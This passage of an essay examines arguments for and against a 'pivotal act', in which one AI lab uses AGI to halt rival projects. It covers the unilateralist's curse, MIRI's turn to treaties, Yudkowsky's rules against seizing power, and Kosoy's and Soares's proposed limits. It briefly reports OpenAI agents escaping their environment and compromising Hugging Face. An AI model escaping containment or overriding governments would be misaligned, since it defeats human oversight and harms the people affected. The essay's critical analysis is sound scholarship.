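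- Non-proliferation let five countries keep their bombs. A halt on superintelligence would have to bind the most powerful countries as well.

Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. Many countries have uranium, but only a few factories make advanced chips, and thousands of people would notice if one of them stopped work or changed hands.

The early nuclear age also suggests that expectations about cooperation can affect whether it happens. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to eliminate the great threats of the twentieth century because leaders treated them as matters of national defence rather than dangers to humanity. The essay argues that Aschenbrenner makes a race more likely by describing it as unavoidable. Critch has much the same worry about laboratories that intend to act alone.

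### Why some defenders now prefer treaties

At least one defender has moved away from the third claim. In a later online discussion, a participant who appears to be Bensinger wrote that AI-enabled pivotal acts no longer seemed the best path, and that humanity should aim for international agreements banning dangerous technology. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, credits Bensinger with a response to Aschenbrenner that proposes an American-led international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence.

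Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to build superintelligence before its rivals and solve alignment as it did so. Bensinger objected that this plan would require major scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has made slow progress. It would also require a large bureaucracy to get a long series of technical decisions exactly right. The government might have only weeks or months to decide whether it could trust a new system's advice before it lost its lead. By contrast, a ban requires governments to agree on a yes-or-no question, and governments often ban things.

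These objections are to a national project, but they apply equally to a laboratory planning a pivotal act. The laboratory would have to solve the same technical problems in the same short time with fewer resources.

One unconvinced commenter remarked that "get everyone to agree with me" is the first step of many terrible plans, and that even a small breakdown in enforcement could quickly lead to catastrophe as chips and methods improved. The commenter thought the choice between a worldwide ban and building superintelligence depended mainly on how likely building it is to end in disaster. Someone who puts that risk at 5% would see the ban as the bigger gamble, while someone who puts it at 90% would think building is riskier.

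MIRI explained in 2024 that it had until recently placed more hope in ending the danger with the help of aligned AI, because the obstacles to a treaty were so obvious. It turned to policy for two reasons. It had lost much of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public response in 2023 had raised its hopes for politics. Its researchers didn't expect a long wait for AGI, and their median estimate in an autumn 2023 poll was nine years. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

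The change is significant because it came from people with strong reasons to defend the original plan. MIRI still described such policy efforts as very unlikely to save humanity, but said every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to.

In the discussion where Bensinger apparently described his change of mind, the other participant suggested trying a halt first and considering "less consensual options" only if it failed. Bensinger, if he was the speaker, asked how anyone would know that the halt had failed, a question the discussion left open. He thought that by the time people were sure, it would probably be too late to try anything else.

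## Whether necessity would permit anyone to act alone

A laboratory might believe that its AGI is aligned and conclude that no government will stop its rivals in time. It might be right, but it would have only its own judgment to go on, and other groups could reach the same conclusion by mistake. Whether it may act therefore depends partly on how far anyone can trust such judgment.

### When the most optimistic group decides

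Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several agents can take a step that affects everybody, whatever the others think. They assume that every agent wants what is best for everyone and honestly estimates whether the step would help. If the step would in fact do harm, and each of N agents has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it would help, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

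1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If ten groups could each carry out a pivotal act, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that it must, the chance that at least one acts is about 40%. This is true even if no group is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic of the ten estimates determines whether anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Real groups' errors aren't independent, since AI researchers read the same papers and forums. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance of a mistake would be only 5%, but asking the other nine for a second opinion would then be useless.

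One example in the paper is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He told nobody until the war began, then confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set Britain's own bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project, having come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

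A defender of pivotal acts could object that only one group will be first to build AGI. But if that group declines to act, a second may face the same choice some months later, and then a third, until one acts. The groups that get that far may also be unusually keen to act. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, some agents lack the means to do something only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed those means.

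Agents can compensate by setting a higher threshold for acting. In the paper's model, the true value of a step and the error in each estimate both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate of at least 1. Suppose four agents consider a harmful step with a true value of −1. If they act on any positive estimate, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them takes the step. With a threshold of 1, the chance falls to about 9%, and a step with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

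A group can also learn from other groups' refusals to act. Suppose that 10% of situations call for one group to act alone, and that a competent group recognizes 90% of these but wrongly sees the same need in 5% of the rest. A group that judges it must act is then right about 67% of the time. If an equally competent group has independently examined the same situation and disagreed, the figure falls to 17%.

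Defenders may reply that the people who disagree haven't understood the danger. A group learns nothing from the refusal of someone who would refuse regardless of the evidence. But a mistaken group would probably think the same of its critics.

The paper's other remedies are to share the reasoning behind a decision and to defer to laws or a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to this until a conference agreed on guidelines the following February. If a group can't consult the others, it can still consider whether most of them would approve. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". The paper leaves open whether such a vote should include only those able to act or everyone affected. This matters a great deal for pivotal acts, because three laboratories might vote two to one for something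 that most of the world would reject.

The curse also applies when any single party can block a step. If ten states each hold a veto over a treaty that humanity needs, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly using it, the chance that at least one blocks the treaty is again about 40%. The curse is therefore an argument against requiring unanimity as well as against acting alone, since both let one party decide.

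Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that people who defied their peers have often done good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. One of their answers is that many outsiders might have voted for the leak. The leak also differs from a pivotal act because Ellsberg gave the public information and let it decide what to do, while a group that destroyed its rivals' hardware would have made the decision for the public.

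### Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power

Yudkowsky himself made one of the best arguments against trusting such a group in 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should overthrow corrupt rulers for everyone's benefit, and then to exploit the power once they had it. If so, people run on "corrupted hardware", and their feeling that it is right to seize power is poor evidence that doing so would help anyone else. He proposes a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when the tribe really would benefit. The rule has to cover those cases because people who are wrong about the benefits will also insist that they are real.

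In *Ethical Injunctions*, published six days later, Yudkowsky warns against allowing for the bias and redoing the calculation, because the new calculation may be corrupt too. He compares relying on it to buying a lottery ticket. Some ticket will win, but nobody can know enough beforehand to justify buying that one.

It isn't obvious how this fits with defending pivotal acts, but part of the answer is that Yudkowsky declined to make such rules absolute. His hard case comes from the Second World War, when saboteurs sank a Norwegian civilian ferry to stop a cargo of heavy water from reaching Germany's nuclear programme, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he couldn't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs. A pivotal act might be another exception, though the ferry is a poor precedent for acting alone, because the saboteurs were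 serving a government at war and had London's approval.

Yudkowsky also thought that the rule applies only to humans. In his view, the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation, which a well-designed AI would have no reason to share. But under MIRI's 2017 plan, people would choose the task and a deliberately limited AGI would carry it out, so the rule would still apply to their decision. The exemption for AI also looks less safe now that Yudkowsky stresses that developers don't design a modern AI's behaviour, and that it does strange things nobody decided on.

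Thinking about pivotal acts in advance fits Yudkowsky's rules better than carrying one out does. He advised people to ask whether they are wiser than their ethics before they are tempted. When MIRI published the 2021 conversations that spread the term "pivotal act", Bensinger told readers who didn't know about ethical injunctions or the unilateralist's curse to read about both. In the spring of 2022, about two months before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warned against rash acts done for humanity's sake. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* paraphrases his warning as saying that if an action is far outside normal behaviour and looks bad to many people, it probably is bad.

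Yudkowsky's recent writing is closer to the rule than to the exception. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), written after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, argues that only lawful force could stop superintelligence. That force would have to apply in every country and be predictable enough that anyone could avoid it by obeying the law. Unlawful violence would fail, he argues, because other companies and researchers would carry on. He writes that being certain of the danger doesn't change this, just as being certain that a child has cancer doesn't make killing puppies a cure.

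This argument doesn't strictly rule out a pivotal act, because it is about acts too weak to stop everyone, and a successful pivotal act would by definition stop everyone. But a sudden attack on the world's chips would fail his test of predictability, because the chips' owners would have had no known rule to obey.

### What the plan does to the planners

Critch's objection applies long before anybody has an AGI to use. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes a hypothetical institution that spends years preparing to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It would have to hire people who tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. They would distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then be reluctant to work with them.

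The distrust would also spread within the team as it grew. Its members would no longer all know each other, and a new employee who voiced a conventional opinion might look like someone about to betray the plan. If the team got a powerful technology, its members would want to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch expects this pressure to make rash decisions hard to prevent.

Rivals would learn of the plan, for example from former employees. They would fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They would also race harder, to keep some control over the future and to make sure their own theory of how to make AI safe prevailed.

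These are predictions, and Critch offers no cases to support them. The fear of rivals is plausible, because it already shapes policy even though no plan for a pivotal act is known. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration says the United States can't pause because China won't. This suggests that a laboratory that ruled out a pivotal act would remove only one of many reasons to race.

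The unilateralist's curse gives some support to Bensinger's warning that a stigma on the subject would leave humanity unprepared. The first remedy for the curse is to share one's reasoning, and people can't do that if the subject is taboo.

But studying pivotal acts is different from urging others to carry them out. One of Critch's commenters thought Critch's opponents were pessimistic rather than confused, but agreed with him that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful. The commenter thought that urging it on laboratories over which one has little influence might be worst of all, because such talk does damage without leading to a workable plan.

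### Promises a project could make

If a project might have to act alone, it could at least limit what it would do. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, considered a world in which one project can build an aligned AI and nobody can organize a trustworthy multinational one. Kosoy proposed that the project publicly commit itself to a set of rules, including these:

- Nobody should predictably regret having supported the project or having failed to oppose it.
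- On Earth, the project obeys international law, and local law where the two are consistent.
- It may break a law only when this is absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, and only as far as necessary.
- It compensates economies that it disrupts and doesn't upset the balance of power by arming one side of a conflict.
- It uses superhuman powers of persuasion only to make valid arguments for valid conclusions.

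Kosoy considered the first rule by far the most important. It would forbid destroying the world's chips, because nearly everybody who owned some would regret not having opposed the project. The exception for catastrophes is narrow. In Kosoy's example, a laboratory is about to build an unaligned AI that would kill millions of people, persuasion has failed, and the authorities won't act in time. The exception would allow the project to stop that laboratory, but not all the others.

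A commenter noticed that the first rule, as written, would let a winning project punish people who hadn't helped it. A bystander to two such projects would then have to guess which would win. Kosoy agreed that the commitments should rule out threats.

Following the rules requires a more capable and better aligned AI than the standard pivotal act does. An AI that destroys chips only has to do one job, while Kosoy's AI has to make plans that respect international law and other people's interests. Kosoy thinks such an AI may be easier to align than a deliberately limited one, which is a minority view among defenders of pivotal acts. If Kosoy is wrong, a project might only be able to build an AI that can't follow the rules.

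In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, accepts that a small group may have to end the acute risk period, but thinks it would be deeply wrong for that group to decide how the future goes. He asks readers to imagine the ancient Romans permanently fixing their morals in place. He thinks the group should therefore remove the immediate danger and leave all other lasting decisions to a process that allows for moral progress.

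A commenter objected that no such process is neutral, because somebody has to choose whose views count and how to combine them, and that choice reflects the chooser's values. The commenter didn't consider this a disaster, but thought Soares shouldn't pretend the process was neutral. Someone replied that they expected people to come to agree on the questions that matter most, such as whether slavery is wrong, and that a rich enough future could let people live differently where they still disagreed. This may be true, but the group's own values would still have some influence on the outcome.

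Soares is optimistic partly because he thinks any team able to end the danger without killing everyone would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people would also want to give the decision away. He also says that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values. But those researchers don't have the power yet, and on Yudkowsky's 2008 account, they would be just as sincere now even if power were going to corrupt them later.

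Somebody also has to prevent new AGI projects before the handover, while humanity deliberates. Soares tells the group not to settle the long-run future, but he doesn't say who would supervise the group in the meantime.

### Who could hold the project to its word

While a laboratory is still weak, courts, employees and investors can punish it for breaking a promise, but these pressures haven't always been enough to make it keep one. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that the company dropped this promise in 2026, and quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, calling the original policy a set of unilateral commitments. A company that finds it too hard to pause alone today might find it even harder to give up control of the world.

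Companies sometimes restrain themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI was responding to a visible failure, and a project that had just won control of AI might not see its own conduct as a failure.

Once a project can overpower every government, no outsider can enforce anything against it, so the means of enforcing its commitments would have to exist beforehand. Other parties could hold some of the keys needed to run the AI, as in Belfield's proposal for locks that open only with the permission of two states. Or the AI could refuse orders that broke the commitments, if outsiders could inspect it and confirm that it would.

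Either arrangement gives other people a say. If a rival state holds a key, the project needs that state's consent to act. If foreign inspectors have to approve the AI's rules before anyone switches it on, the project has to negotiate those rules. A group can therefore make its promises believable only by giving up some of its freedom to act alone. If it insists on keeping all of that freedom, everyone else has to rely on its character.

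### What evidence would be enough

A commenter asked Kosoy how a project could know, before acting, that one actor had to save everybody. The commenter feared an argument like the one von Neumann made for attacking the Soviet Union. Such arguments are hard to check because their central premise is a forecast that only time can test, and their conclusion is that there is no time to wait.

Kosoy answered that the project would need to know only that its AI was aligned, which it could establish with a detailed mathematical theory and experiments that test the theory's assumptions. This is the right kind of evidence because outsiders could check it too. It would be enough for Kosoy's plan, in which the AI looks for a course of action within the rules, but justifying a standard pivotal act would also require evidence that the other projects are about to cause a catastrophe and that governments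 won't stop them.

The commenter was most worried about plans that slightly improve humanity's chances if the planner's theory is right but do enormous damage if it is wrong. Suppose a group's theory has probability p of being true. If it is true, a pivotal act raises humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 50%. If it is false, the act lowers the chance from 95% to 75%. The act improves the overall chance whenever p is above one third. The group that was 67% likely to be right would therefore go ahead, but it would not do so after one competent dissent had reduced that probability to 17%.

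But suppose that, according to the theory, everyone will certainly die without the act and certainly live with it. The threshold then falls to about 17%, and the same group could barely justify acting despite the dissent. In this kind of calculation, a more extreme prediction needs less evidence to justify acting on it, which is a good reason not to let the people who make the prediction do the calculation alone.

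The commenter suggested solving this by choosing an act that matters only if the theory is true and fails harmlessly otherwise. Barten's idea of an aligned superintelligence that demonstrates its power, warns the public and switches itself off comes fairly close. If the theory behind it were wrong, humanity would lose little except some peace of mind, assuming the AI did switch itself off. Destroying the world's hardware would do serious harm even if the theory were false.

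A group might also cite the failure of politics as evidence that it has to act. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that AI workers asked Washington in July to help build a plan for slowing down, and by September the administration was still saying that it couldn't pause. But the reason it gave was that China would continue, which is an objection to pausing alone and little evidence about whether the two countries would pause together.

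Bensinger thinks a pivotal act may well be necessary, but warned against the fallacy "something must be done, and this is something". Even if a group had shown that the danger was real and that politics had failed, it would still have to show that its particular act would work and would leave the world safer. If these four claims were independent and the group were 80% sure of each, it should be only about 41% sure that all four were true.

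Evidence strong enough to establish all four would probably also persuade some people with the authority to act. If inspectors from several countries, including a rival, agreed that a particular laboratory was about to release a catastrophic AI, at least one government would probably try to stop it. The remaining cases are emergencies in which the evidence is clear but there are only hours or days to act. Kosoy's exception is meant for such cases and would permit a project to stop one laboratory and then answer for doing so.
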